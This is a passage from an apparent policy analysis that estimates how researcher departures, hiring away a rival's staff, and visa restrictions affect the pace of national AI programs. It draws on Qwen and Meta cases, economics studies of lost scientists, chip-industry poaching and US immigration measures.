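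Alibaba was also splitting the Qwen team by function at the same time and merging the parts with other groups. It had brought in a researcher from Google DeepMind, whom many employees expected to take over post-training. Lu (2026), in *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says*, quotes a source who linked the Qwen head's exit to Alibaba's practice of setting teams against each other on the same project. Employees complained of too little compute, and managers promised more resources. If Alibaba kept that promise, the extra compute may have hidden a loss of skill. Any slowdown could have come from the reorganization that drove people out rather than from their absence.

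Researchers who resign can also time their exit, hand over their work and answer former colleagues' questions afterwards, unlike researchers whom a foreign state removes. At all four laboratories, people left by choice and over months or years, so none of these cases shows how a program would cope if its core team disappeared at once.

### How late could Qwen have been?

The formula for delay shows roughly what the investor's estimate requires. Press accounts give no total for the March resignations, so this example assumes that six people left a core team of 100.

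| Assumption about the six | Share of work lost | Recovery time | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each did as much as an average colleague | 6% | 6 months | 0.2 months |
| Each did ten times as much | 39% | 12 months | 2.3 months |
| Each did about 16 times as much | 50% | 24 months | 6 months |

The investor's lower figure holds only under the assumptions in the last row, or equally extreme ones. Under those assumptions, the team would still have been recovering in November, so only about 3.5 of the six months of delay would have built up by then.

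The release dates allow a rough check on how late Qwen4-Max could have been. Alibaba released Qwen3 in late April 2025, Qwen3.5 about ten months later and Qwen4-Max about nine months after that. Without a one-year delay, Qwen4-Max would have come out in November 2025, before Qwen3.5 existed. Without a six-month delay, it would have come out in mid-May 2026, only three months after Qwen3.5. Neither date is believable for this model. A two-month delay is quite possible, and so is no delay.

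The calculation leaves out how the departures affected the people who stayed. If the whole team had spent two weeks worrying about its future instead of working, the loss would have been half a month, more than twice the delay in the first row. A technical lead's main contribution may also be deciding which experiments get compute, and a successor who chose poorly could waste everyone else's work. The share of effective work lost would then be far larger than the share the leavers had done themselves.

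### Where AI workers move

The four cases involve famous laboratories, which journalists watch closely. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers a much broader group. It uses a database of about 535 million employment records to reconstruct moves between listed companies from 2010 to 2022, in separate networks for the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. It counts workers as AI talent if the title or description of the job they left contained one of 213 AI-related terms.

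AI hiring became more concentrated between 2010 and 2022. The 10% of companies that hired the most AI workers made 55.8% of AI hires in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. The equivalent figure for other workers stayed near 83%, so the rise was specific to AI, but AI hiring was still less concentrated than other hiring in 2022.

Yet the companies at the center kept changing. Li and colleagues ranked companies by PageRank, a score that gives more weight to hires from central companies, and treated the top tenth as the core. In the American network for AI workers, 72.6% of core companies were still in the core a year later, on average, compared with 90.5% for other workers. In Europe, the figures were 66.9% and 91.0%.

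Some of that turnover may be statistical noise. Far fewer people move between AI jobs than between other jobs, so a few hires can change a company's rank. In Southeast Asia, only 32.0% of the AI core stayed in place each year.

Companies that attract AI workers seem to gain from it. When a company's position improved by one standard deviation, its value the next year was about 2.3% higher, even after the researchers controlled for the size of its workforce and its assets. They suggest that new hires bring knowledge, but acknowledge that a company with good prospects may attract both workers and investors.

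The study provides little direct evidence about frontier programs. It leaves out private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, all Chinese companies, and everything after 2022. Its ten most central American companies include Walmart and General Motors, which employ many people in AI-related jobs but don't train frontier models. It does show that AI workers changed jobs fairly often even before the recent boom, and that companies had more trouble keeping them than other staff.

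### One company or a whole country

People who leave an AI company often join or start a rival in the same country. The four people on 冯's list who left DeepSeek all went to other Chinese companies, and Qwen's former technical lead founded one in Shanghai. The coding lead who joined Meta is the exception. Most of the senior people who left OpenAI likewise joined or founded American companies.

For a foreign state that wants to slow a country down, the important question is how far the second-best laboratory trails the best one. Suppose that the leading laboratory loses key persons and arrives *D* months late at some capability, while the runner-up was always going to arrive *G* months after the leader's original date. The country then reaches the capability late by whichever number is smaller:

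national delay = min(*D*, *G*)

If a country's leading laboratory falls 4.5 months behind schedule and the runner-up was two months behind it, the country loses two months. It loses less if the leader's former staff join the runner-up and speed it up. This estimate is too low only where the runner-up relies on the leader's published methods and models, because a delay at the leader then slows the runner-up too.

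China and the United States both have several strong laboratories. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* lists Tencent's Hunyuan 4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro among other recent Chinese launches. To delay China by several months, a rival would have to slow most of these companies at about the same time, which would involve hundreds of people instead of a handful. A country with one leading laboratory, such as France with Mistral, is far more exposed because *G* is very large and any delay to the company delays the country by the same amount.

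## What happens to research when leading scientists are lost?

The people who left OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba chose when to go, and some probably went because their project was already in trouble. Economists who study other fields avoid this problem by looking at sudden deaths and political dismissals, whose timing has little to do with how the research was going. They compare the scientists, institutions or fields that lost someone with similar ones that didn't.

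When a leading scientist is lost, the people who worked with them produce less for years, and a university department can suffer for decades. But the scientist's field often carries on at the same pace because other people take up the work.

### What collaborators lose

In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, at 67 or younger and while still active in research. These "superstars" belonged to roughly the top 5% of their profession by funding, citations, patents or prizes. The economists matched 5,267 of the dead scientists' coauthors, nearly all at US medical schools, with coauthors of stars who had not died. The paired coauthors' output had followed similar paths until the star's death.

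After a star died, a coauthor's output fell by about 8% relative to the matched group, in a measure that gives more weight to papers in often-cited journals. Excluding papers written with the star, the fall was about 5%. The fall took three or four years to become statistically significant, and the coauthors' output never recovered. Part of the delay was probably because they could still work through the star's last ideas and their grants typically ran for three to five years. The average star had 47 coauthors in the data, so an 8% fall for each adds up to the work of about four people, in addition to the loss of the star's own work.

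Most ties between stars and their coauthors were weak. On average, a pair had written fewer than three papers together, the last of them nine years before the star died, so few coauthors can have been waiting for the star to finish a joint project. Coauthors at the star's institution lost no more than those elsewhere. Coauthors of stars well connected to the panels that review federal grants also lost no more than other coauthors.

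The research topic mattered more. According to the study's coefficients, the quarter of coauthors whose subjects were closest to the star's lost about 17%, compared with 6 or 7% for the rest, though the difference is barely statistically significant. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas they couldn't replace.

Inventors are a closer match for the staff of an AI company, since many work in corporate laboratories. In *Team-specific capital and innovation* (2018), Jaravel, Petkova and Bell used tax and patent records for all US patent inventors from 1996 to 2012 to compare co-inventors of people who died prematurely with co-inventors of people who had not died. A 2015 draft by Jaravel and colleagues counted 4,714 premature deaths in their data. Eight years after the death, the surviving co-inventors earned 4% less than the comparison group and had 15%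 fewer patents, weighted by citations.

The losses came mainly from close-knit teams, and the economists ruled out disruption at the employer as the main cause. They attribute the losses to "team-specific capital", the value that people build up by working together and can't take to a new partner. Among the life scientists, by contrast, frequent coauthors of the star did not lose significantly more than occasional ones, and they seem to have made up for part of the loss by writing more with others. This is probably because academic coauthors often run their own laboratories, while co-inventors may depend on each other for the same product.

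### What institutions lose

In 1933 the new Nazi government began to dismiss Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars from German universities. Some departments lost many of their scientists and others lost none. Waldinger's *Peer Effects in Science* (2009) used data on all physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938 to test whether those who stayed became less productive. The final version, published in 2012, found no evidence that they did, even when their department had lost very distinguished colleagues. This agrees with the American result that coauthors at the star's own institution lost no more productivity than those elsewhere.

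The departments themselves did much worse. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) compared the dismissals with the wartime bombing of university buildings. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, versus 0.05 for losing 10% of its buildings. The bombed departments recovered, but the effect of the dismissals was still visible in 1980.

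Both of Waldinger's findings can be true because a department's output also depends on who fills the empty posts. If the replacements are less able than the scientists who were lost, total output falls even though everyone who stayed works as well as before. Waldinger found that dismissing a star did far more damage than dismissing an average scientist, because stars attract other successful scientists. A department that loses its stars may therefore hire weaker scientists for a generation, even after it has filled the original vacancies.

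These estimates compare departments with each other, so they don't measure Germany's total loss. A good physicist who avoided a weakened department may have taken a post at another German university, which would make the national loss smaller than the departmental figures suggest. But damage that affected all departments equally, such as isolation from foreign colleagues, would not show up in the comparison.

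### What happens to the field

The results for whole fields are the least encouraging for a state that hopes to slow research by removing scientists. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined the narrow subfields in which 452 star life scientists had worked before they died, some suddenly and some after an illness. An algorithm grouped papers on similar topics, which produced 3,076 subfields that had lost a star. The paper compared these with 31,142 subfields whose stars were still alive.

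Papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers in these subfields, so the rise added more papers than the fall removed. Total output went up by about 5%, which is not statistically distinguishable from no change. By the fifth year, the additional papers fully made up for the missing ones.

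The economists were surprised that most of the growth came from outsiders who had published little or nothing on the topic before, rather than from the star's rivals within the subfield. The outsiders' papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. They addressed the subfield's central questions but used newer ideas and rarely built on the star's work.

The stars don't seem to have excluded outsiders on purpose. In their last five years, only three of the 452 stars sat on a federal grant panel and another three edited a journal. Outsiders apparently preferred not to challenge a dominant figure, and the growth was concentrated in subfields that had lost an especially accomplished star. Fewer outsiders seem to have entered subfields where the star's collaborators controlled much of the funding, although that evidence is weaker.

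The newcomers did not publish more overall. They moved into the subfield from other topics, on which they presumably published less. The study therefore shows that researchers can change topics to make up for the loss of a star scientist, but not that science as a whole gains when one dies.

A field is also international, so the outsiders who help it recover may not help a national AI program. The program benefits from their work if they publish it, or if they live in the same country and are willing to join. If they work in secret for a foreign competitor, the field may recover while the program falls behind.

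### How much of this applies to AI laboratories

No well-known study of this kind covers AI research. One would be hard to do because economists rely on public papers and patents, and the leading American companies now keep much of their work secret. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) follows established authors at NeurIPS and ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, but it examines how they adapted to deep learning, not what happened when they lost colleagues.

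In that study, the number of established authors who published at the two conferences fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015. Some of the drop may be due to how the study selected its group. Even so, AI advanced quickly in those years while many established researchers were missing from its main conferences, which fits the finding that newcomers can sustain a field. The episode also suggests that AI expertise can go out of date quickly. Once a laboratory has switched to new methods, having lost an expert in the old ones no longer hurts it much.

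AI programs also work to deadlines much shorter than the time these effects took to develop. Suppose that one death reduced the output of everyone else in an AI laboratory by 15% after eight years, as it did for co-inventors, and that the shortfall grew at a constant rate. The accumulated delay would be 0.1 months after one year, 0.5 months after two, 1.8 months after four and 7.2 months after eight. OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018, so eight years covers the whole history of the series. A rival concerned with the next two years would gain about two weeks, plus any delay from losing the researcher's own work.

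That estimate may understate the early effect. Papers and patents appear well after the work behind them, so an immediate fall in productivity shows up late in the data. People who prepare the same training run every day may also be affected sooner by losing a colleague than academics who last wrote a paper together nine years ago.

But the estimate also assumes that one death affects everybody. When a model has hundreds of contributors, most of them hardly know the person who died, and Waldinger found no harm to scientists who only shared a department with those the government dismissed. The losses should fall mainly on the few colleagues who worked closely with the person or depended on their ideas.

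Losing many people at once could be worse than these figures imply. In the studies of deaths, a typical collaborator lost one person and kept all their other partners. If half of a close team disappears, the survivors have fewer partners left to rely on, so multiplying the effect of a single death would understate the damage. The German dismissals, the only case here in which institutions lost several scientists together, had the longest-lasting effect.

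AI laboratories can be expected to recover faster than German universities did, mainly because they can hire more easily. The universities had to find replacements under a dictatorship that had driven out many of the best candidates, and later in a country that had lost a war. An AI company can recruit from competitors at any time and offer far more money than a university. It could still suffer a lasting decline if the people who left were the reason others wanted to work there. Younger researchers reportedly followed Qwen's technical lead out of Alibaba, which suggests that a leader can be the reason others stay, but the company's later releases show little sign of a decline so far.

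A shortage of chips reduces the harm to a laboratory that loses ordinary researchers, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to enter the field. A biologist can move into a neighboring subfield with a modest grant, whereas only a few organizations can train a frontier model. Azoulay and colleagues expected insiders to take over where research needs costly equipment, and they left open whether their findings apply to industrial research. They found effects of similar size in subfields that rely heavily on clinical trials, which also need a large infrastructure, but only a tenth of the subfields were in this group, too few for a firm result.

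Waldinger's comparison of people and buildings is also not evidence that an AI program depends more on researchers than on compute. A mathematician could keep working after a bomb hit the department, but nobody can train a large model without chips. Universities found it easier to rebuild lecture halls and laboratories than to find scientists as good as those they had lost, whereas a Chinese laboratory under American export controls could find advanced chips harder to replace than engineers.

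Finally, an accident or an illness doesn't frighten the victim's colleagues into leaving the field, so the studies of deaths can't show how far an attack would deter other researchers. They also can't show whether anger and extra funding would cancel out the damage. Iran's nuclear program provides more direct evidence on both questions.

### When another country gains the scientists

Many of the scientists whom the Nazi government dismissed emigrated, so economists could also study the effect on the countries that received them. In *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014) found that patenting by US inventors rose by 31% after 1933 in the fields of chemists who moved to the United States, relative to the fields of other German chemists. According to *Jews who fled Nazis revolutionized US science, Stanford economist says* (2014), the study covered 1920 to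 1970 and used the patent histories of more than 500,000 US inventors. NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014) adds that patenting stayed high into the 1950s.

The economists chose chemistry because companies usually patent chemical inventions. In an article for the Cato Institute, they explain that the contribution of émigré physicists, including those on the Manhattan Project, is hard to measure because much of their work was secret and few of them patented it. The contribution of a researcher who joins a frontier AI company today is hard to measure for the same reasons.

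Emigrants might have moved into fields that were about to grow anyway, so the economists also based estimates on the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when none of them could have known they would have to leave. These estimates confirmed a substantial increase.

The 31% is still a difference between fields, so it may overstate what the country gained. If the newcomers drew American chemists away from other topics, patenting in those topics would have fallen, and the gap would have widened without any increase in the total. The study of subfields whose star scientists had died found this kind of shift among life scientists.

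In a draft of their study, Moser and colleagues (2013) attribute most of the American gain to researchers whom the émigrés attracted to their fields, not to higher productivity among inventors already working there. The German departments, having lost their stars, could no longer attract good successors. When scientists move from one country to another, the gap between the two can therefore change by much more than the movers' own output.

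The studies measure the German losses in standard deviations of departmental output and the American gains in percentages of patents, so they can't show which was larger. But scientists who had been killed or imprisoned instead of emigrating would have attracted no one to American chemistry. The émigrés' effect took years to build up, whereas an AI company that hires an experienced researcher usually hopes for results in months.

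Researchers may stay more productive if they move as a team. In *Teams and Bankruptcy*, Baghai, Silva and Ye studied US inventors whose employers went bankrupt. Inventors who depended on their team produced fewer and less influential patents afterwards, but those who moved to a new company together became more productive. A competitor that hires a close-knit group from a laboratory may therefore gain the group's working relationships as well as its people, but much of that value would be lost if the group scattered across several employers.

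## Can hiring away a rival's researchers slow it?

Hiring is the mildest way to take researchers from a rival program. It is usually legal, the researcher chooses to move, and the rival can try to win them back. It can also change the gap between the two programs from both sides, because one gains the labor that the other loses. The rival loses the researcher's work immediately, but the new employer may wait months for them to do useful work. Meta's attempt to rebuild its AI program in 2025 is the best indication of how long that takes.

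### Meta's hiring campaign

In June 2025, two months after the disappointing launch of Llama 4, Meta bought 49% of the data-labeling startup Scale AI for $14.3 billion and hired its chief executive to lead a new superintelligence lab. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that Meta was offering his employees signing bonuses of up to $100 million and even more in annual pay. According to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says Meta Offered OpenAI Staffers $100 Million Bonuses* (2025), he said none of OpenAI's best people had accepted so far.

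The $100 million figure comes from Altman, who had an interest in making Meta look desperate. Fortune (2025) noted that other reports disputed that the offers included signing bonuses, but it also cited a package of more than $200 million over several years for the former head of Apple's foundation models. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* recounts that Meta's chief technology officer told employees that only a small number of leadership roles commanded a premium.

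An internal Meta memo, described in eWeek's *Meta's New Superintelligence Division*, listed 11 new hires besides the laboratory's two leaders. Seven of the 11 came from OpenAI. It also set a goal of reaching the frontier "in the next year or so". By September Meta had recruited more than 50 people, including at least 21 from OpenAI and more than a dozen from Google, according to *Meta's Elite AI Unit Sparks Tension With Old Guard*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times.

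Meta had trouble keeping some of its recruits. Two left for OpenAI within weeks. According to the Journal's sources, a co-creator of ChatGPT decided in his first week at Meta to go back to OpenAI, and stayed only after Meta made him chief scientist and tripled his pay. Meta says he was the team's scientific lead from the first day.

### How soon the new team produced results

Meta released the team's first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026) reported that the team had built it in nine months and that Meta admitted a gap in coding. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gave the model 52 points on the testing firm's index of general capability, behind only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18 a year earlier, but without the extended reasoning that Muse Spark uses, so the difference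 overstates what the new team added.

Leading models kept improving, and an updated version in July scored 51 on a revised index, nine points behind the leader, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026). In October Meta launched Muse Wonder Full, which came within two points of the leading Claude Opus 5.5, according to Riley's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* (2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) dates the start of the overhaul to 14 months earlier. A company with enough money and chips therefore needed about nine months to become competitive again and a little over a year to come close to the lead.

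It is unclear how much of this progress came from the recruits, because Meta also bought a great deal of compute. It planned to spend between $125 billion and $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, up from $72.2 billion the year before, according to Observer's *Alexandr Wang Defends Meta’s Muse Spark as an ‘Appetizer’* (2026). It trained Muse Wonder at a new data center with about a gigawatt of power. In Engadget's *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier*, Mark Zuckerberg credits both the investment in compute and the team's scientific work.

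One of Meta's claims does suggest that the researchers mattered. According to Fortune (2026), the company says its new methods could match Llama 4 Maverick's capabilities with less than a tenth of the compute, an efficiency gain that more chips can't explain. However, other laboratories had published a year's worth of better methods by then, and Meta's existing staff could have adopted some of them.

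OpenAI shows little sign of having slowed down. It released GPT-5 in August 2025, soon after the first departures, and its GPT-5.4 was still ahead of Meta's Muse Spark the following April. The formula for delay also gives a small effect. Suppose OpenAI had 1,000 researchers and engineers and lost 21. If those 21 were average and took six months to replace, the delay would be about two days. If each did ten times as much as a colleague and took a year to replace, it would be about one month. Meta's campaign did much more to help Meta catch up than to slow OpenAI.

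### Recruiting across borders

Meta's hiring campaign did little to change the balance between the United States and China. Many of the recruits were originally from China, but most came from other American companies, so their moves took nothing from a Chinese program. Direct hires from Chinese frontier laboratories, such as the hiring of Qwen's coding lead in January 2026, seem to be rare.

Chinese companies also try to recruit American AI experts. Rehman's examples include ByteDance, Alibaba and Meituan, which do so partly through their offices in Silicon Valley. Researchers who join these offices don't have to leave California, which removes one of the main obstacles to hiring them. Rehman also describes the bonuses and research grants that Beijing offers to returning scientists, known as "sea turtles", who set up laboratories in China.

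Several researchers returned to senior posts at Chinese companies in 2025 and 2026. ByteDance put a former vice president of Google DeepMind in charge of basic AI research in early 2025, and Tencent made a former OpenAI researcher its chief AI scientist that December. Alibaba's recruit from Google DeepMind arrived shortly before the resignations at Qwen. In each case an American laboratory lost one person out of hundreds, while the Chinese company gained somebody who had seen which methods work at the largest scale and which don't. Trade-secret law does limit what a new employee may pass on.

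Nobody has published a good count of these moves. The employment study by Li and colleagues leaves out every move between companies headquartered in different markets. Carnegie's follow-up suggests a slow flow of researchers back to China, but the study ended in 2025 and did not cover anyone who arrived in the United States after 2019.

China may also search for recruits systematically. According to Newsweek, a state-backed platform in Shenzhen called Supermind uses AI to track millions of scientists and engineers worldwide, to help Chinese institutions find new technologies and people worth hiring. Such a database could help in fields where experts are hard to find, but it would add less in frontier AI, where researchers sign their papers. Zuckerberg reportedly made his own list of candidates by searching research papers for the most-cited authors.

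### The precedent of the chip engineers

The chip industry has a longer record of cross-border hiring. TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea lead the world in making advanced chips, and Chinese manufacturers have recruited from both for years. Outsiders can see roughly what the recruiters gained by taking apart products that contain each new generation of chips. Samsung was also a recruiter before Chinese firms began hiring from it.

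| Company | Whom it hired | What followed | Time after hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | A senior research manager from TSMC, in 2011 | 14-nanometer processors in early 2015 | About 3.5 years |
| SMIC (China) | The same manager, in 2017 | 14-nanometer chips in late 2019 | About 2 years |
| CXMT (China) | Former Samsung engineers, from 2016 | 10-nanometer-class memory chips in 2023 | About 7 years |
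| HSMC (China) | More than 50 former TSMC employees, from 2019 | Closed in 2021 without commercial production | None |

When the manager arrived at SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, the company was still struggling with 28-nanometer chips (smaller numbers mean newer generations). In a December 2020 letter, he wrote that he and about 2,000 engineers had since developed every generation down to 7 nanometers, work that would normally take a decade or more. He was threatening to resign at the time and had reason to stress his own role, but analysts later found 7-nanometer SMIC chips in products on sale.

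TSMC doesn't seem to have slowed after losing him. Samsung briefly overtook it and won part of Apple's processor orders for 2015, but Apple went back to using only TSMC the next year. TSMC mass-produced 7-nanometer chips in 2018 and 5-nanometer chips in 2020. As with Meta and OpenAI, the gap narrowed because the recruiter sped up.

HSMC's failure shows that experienced people can do little without capital and machines. Nikkei Asia reported in August 2020 that HSMC and another new Chinese chipmaker had together hired more than 100 TSMC veterans at generous salaries. HSMC then ran out of money. An AI company that hired 50 excellent researchers but lacked the compute for large training runs would probably waste most of their experience too.

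CXMT is a less clear example because South Korean prosecutors allege that former Samsung employees passed on confidential details of Samsung's manufacturing process, so CXMT's progress can't show what hiring alone achieves. The Chinese government also invested heavily in both CXMT and SMIC.

AI companies can expect results sooner than chipmakers did, because they don't need to install and tune hundreds of machines before they can test a new method. Meta took nine months, less than half as long as SMIC. But the advantage a researcher brings probably also wears off sooner, because competitors often reproduce a new method within months.

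### What would it cost?

Any state that can afford a frontier AI program can also afford to hire away a rival's researchers. If its companies hired 50 of them at $100 million each, the total would be $5 billion. That is about 0.7% of the roughly $725 billion in capital spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and 3 to 4% of Meta's planned spending alone.

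The price looks much higher per month of delay. If the 50 were average members of a team of 1,000 and the rival replaced them in six months, it would lose less than five days, at a cost of about $33 billion per month of delay. If each did ten times as much work as a colleague and took a year to replace, the rival would lose about two months, at around $2.4 billion per month. Both figures assume that labor is what currently limits the pace of research. If the rival is short of chips instead, each month of delay costs even more. The hirer also gets 50 researchers for its money, so a company may find the deal worthwhile even if it barely slows the rival.

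The recruits' pay is also only part of the cost. Some of Meta's existing employees lobbied for raises after learning what the recruits earned, and at least one left despite a grant worth millions. A raise of $2 million for each of 1,000 colleagues would add $2 billion. The targeted company has to spend more too. OpenAI paid its research and engineering staff one-time bonuses in August 2025, some worth millions of dollars.

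The first hires could make later ones cheaper if good researchers want to work with them, as the émigré chemists' American colleagues apparently did. Li and colleagues found only a small effect of this kind. They estimate that an American company with twice as many past AI hires as another attracts about 2.06 times as many new ones, compared with 1.95 times for other workers. That difference is too small for a company to keep attracting researchers for long after one burst of spending.

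### Why money may not be enough

Many of these researchers are already rich, or expect to be. Meta's AI chief said that most of his recruits had very good financial prospects where they were. In Observer's *Meta Didn’t Win Top A.I. Talent With Cash Alone* (2026), he says they joined for the compute available to each researcher, small teams and support for ambitious ideas. *Meta’s new hires offer a peek into superintelligence plans* (Jones, 2025) reports that Altman told his staff, "Missionaries will beat mercenaries." Both men were defending their companies, but they agree that pay isn't the only thing that matters. A government with plenty of cash but no frontier laboratory would have little besides money to offer.

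Researchers who move for a better offer may move again. Albergotti (2026) reported in Semafor that one of Meta's most prominent recruits left in September 2026, after delaying his departure until the company had launched its new models and assistant. Meta didn't lose everything it had paid for, because his colleagues keep what they learned from him.

Family and loyalty matter more when the rival is in another country. Some young researchers already return to China for family, and an American company would have to overcome the same pull to hire them away again. Rehman warns that relatives who stay behind may also face pressure from their government. Patriotism is harder to measure, because a researcher who turns down a foreign offer may just have a good job at home. It probably matters more when the offer comes from a country that is openly trying to slow the AI program of the researcher's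 own country.

Governments on both sides can also obstruct recruitment. If a recruit has to wait a year for the security vetting that Rehman proposes, the old employer has already lost them, but they can't yet contribute to the new one. The home country can impose exit controls or block a deal. Beijing, for example, intervened in Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese founders.

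Finally, the rival can promote from within, as OpenAI did when its chief scientist left, and a Chinese program has a large domestic pool to choose from. A senior researcher's departure also frees compute that a younger colleague may use well. If the rival can fill its vacancies within a year, one round of hiring causes at most a temporary shortage. To sustain the shortage, a state would have to hire another group every year, and each time the best remaining candidates would be those who had already refused.

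## Do visa and travel restrictions slow a rival or supply it with talent?

A researcher who accepts a job abroad usually needs a visa, so the new country's government has a say in the move. It can use that power against a rival by keeping out the rival's students and researchers so that they learn less, by preventing those already in the country from going home, or by admitting them readily so that the rival loses them.

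Shutting people out and drawing them in are opposite policies toward the same student. Which does more to slow China depends largely on how many Chinese students would have stayed abroad after their degrees. Call that share *p*, and let *t* be the share of rejected applicants who move to a third country for good. Let *r* be the research output of a returnee with American training, as a multiple of what the same person would have produced after training in China. Refusing visas then reduces China's output only if:

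*r* > (1 − *t*) / (1 − *p*)

At MacroPolo's stay rate of 88%, and if every rejected applicant remained in China, American training would have to make a returnee more than eight times as productive for visa denials to slow China's program. The threshold would be about four times if half of the rejected applicants went to third countries. It would be two times if every rejected applicant remained in China but only half of the admitted students stayed in America.

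The formula leaves out stolen secrets, which a single returnee could carry home, and it counts all returnees the same. But it also leaves out the work that students who stay do for the United States, and including that work would further weaken the case for refusing students.

### American rules in late 2026

The United States has restrictions of several kinds, some of which the courts have blocked.

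| Measure | Whom it affects | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proclamation 10043 (2020) | Chinese graduate students and scholars with links to military research | In place |
| Announcement on Chinese student visas (May 2025) | Students with Communist Party ties or in "critical fields" | No mass revocation followed |
| $100,000 H-1B fee (September 2025) | Newly hired skilled workers outside the country | Extended to September 2027, but two courts block it |
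| Four-year limit on student stays (July 2026) | Foreign students and exchange visitors | Blocked by a court before it took effect |
| Fee for work after a degree (October 2026) | Colleges whose foreign graduates want work experience | Proposed |

Proclamation 10043 is the only one of these restrictions aimed at knowledge that could help China's military. The White House (2020) justified it by arguing that Beijing used some students, mostly postgraduate and postdoctoral, to collect American intellectual property. The proclamation exempts undergraduates but bars anyone else who has worked for, studied at or done research for an entity that supports China's "military-civil fusion strategy". Binghamton University advises its students that the government has not clearly defined the categories. According to TIME, about 1,000 scholars lost their visas under the proclamation. Georgetown's Center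 for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2021 that it could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 new graduate students a year, from a yearly intake of about 19,000 Chinese science and engineering students.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio's 2025 promise to "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas sounded far broader, but three months later President Trump said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students, more than twice as many as the United States had. In the year after Trump returned to office, the State Department revoked about 8,000 student visas across all nationalities, according to Higher Ed Dive's *The state of international enrollment in 6 charts*.

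The H-1B is the main American work visa for skilled foreigners. In June 2026 a federal court in Massachusetts ruled that the $100,000 H-1B fee was an unlawful tax, according to National Law Review's *Federal Court Vacates $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026). A California court also blocked the fee in September. The government has appealed. Business Today's *H 1B $100,000 fee update US approves petitions without payment* (2026) reports that officials are approving petitions without the fee but will collect it if the court orders are lifted.

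The $100,000 H-1B fee was poorly suited to slowing China's AI program. People born in China received about 12% of H-1B approvals in the 2024 fiscal year, compared with 71% for people born in India, according to Hindustan Times' *$100,000 H-1B visa fee extended by another year* (2026). The fee also didn't apply to foreigners already in the country on student visas, the usual route for Chinese researchers with American degrees, according to Business Standard's *H-1B shock continues* (2026). It did apply to experienced engineers hired directly from laboratories in Beijing or Hangzhou, whose departure would hurt a Chinese program most. A company that pays such engineers millions can easily afford the fee, but a university or young startup may not be able to.

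A newer proposal would affect more of the people the United States has already trained. Optional Practical Training lets foreign graduates in science and engineering work for up to three years, which gives them time to obtain a longer visa. The government wants colleges to pay up to $100,000 for each student they recommend for the program, according to Higher Ed Dive's *International student enrollment fell 2.7% in 2025-26*. In a survey described in 凤凰网's *赴美留学生正在减少，多国学子开始转投中国* (2026), 95% of American colleges said foreign students would probably consider other countries if the program did not exist. The fee could therefore lower *p* without keeping knowledge from people who already have their degrees.

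### China's talent visa and the NeurIPS dispute

China, by contrast, has eased entry. Since October 2025 it has offered a K visa to young foreigners with science and technology degrees, who can apply without an invitation from a Chinese employer. Most returning researchers hold Chinese passports and don't need it. It could help those who have become American citizens, who need a visa because China does not recognize dual nationality. The number of AI researchers who have used it is unknown.

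Restrictions can also apply to a conference's papers. In March 2026 NeurIPS announced that it could not accept submissions from anyone on a US Treasury sanctions list or affiliated with those on it. Chinese scientific societies called for a boycott. *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, put the number of Chinese entities on the list at 873. The organizers apologized within days, blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers and revised the text.

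By then the China Association for Science and Technology had said it would stop funding travel to the conference and no longer count papers published there as qualifying research for its funding programs, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities* (2026). If Chinese researchers respond by publishing elsewhere, China's share of NeurIPS authors will fall even if no researchers leave the country, and author counts will become a less reliable way for analysts to compare the two countries.

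Barring someone from NeurIPS would do little to keep them from learning, since the conference's papers are free online. But they would lose contacts and job offers, including offers from American companies. A US visa matters less for attendance this year, because NeurIPS (2026) will hold its main meeting in Sydney in December, with satellite meetings in Atlanta and Paris.

### Fewer Chinese students

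Chinese enrollment in the United States has fallen for six years in a row. IIE's *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students in 2025-2026 School Year* (2026) reports 254,458 Chinese students in the 2025/26 academic year, including graduates in work training. That is 31.7% below the 2019/20 peak. Chinese undergraduate numbers have halved from their peak, while graduate student numbers have fallen by 16.8%, according to calculations from the same annual survey in 虎嗅网's *中国赴美留学少了一半，全球首次大降温，最新门户开放报告数据惊人* (2026).

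Proclamation 10043 can't explain the fall among undergraduates, who are exempt. The pandemic, a shrinking college-age population in China, cost and better universities at home probably all played a part. The proclamation could matter more for graduate students, whose number is about 23,000 below the peak. If it keeps out 3,000 new students a year who would each have stayed two years, enrollment is 6,000 lower. If it keeps out 5,000 a year who would each have spent five years on a doctorate, enrollment is 25,000 lower, enough to account for the whole decline.

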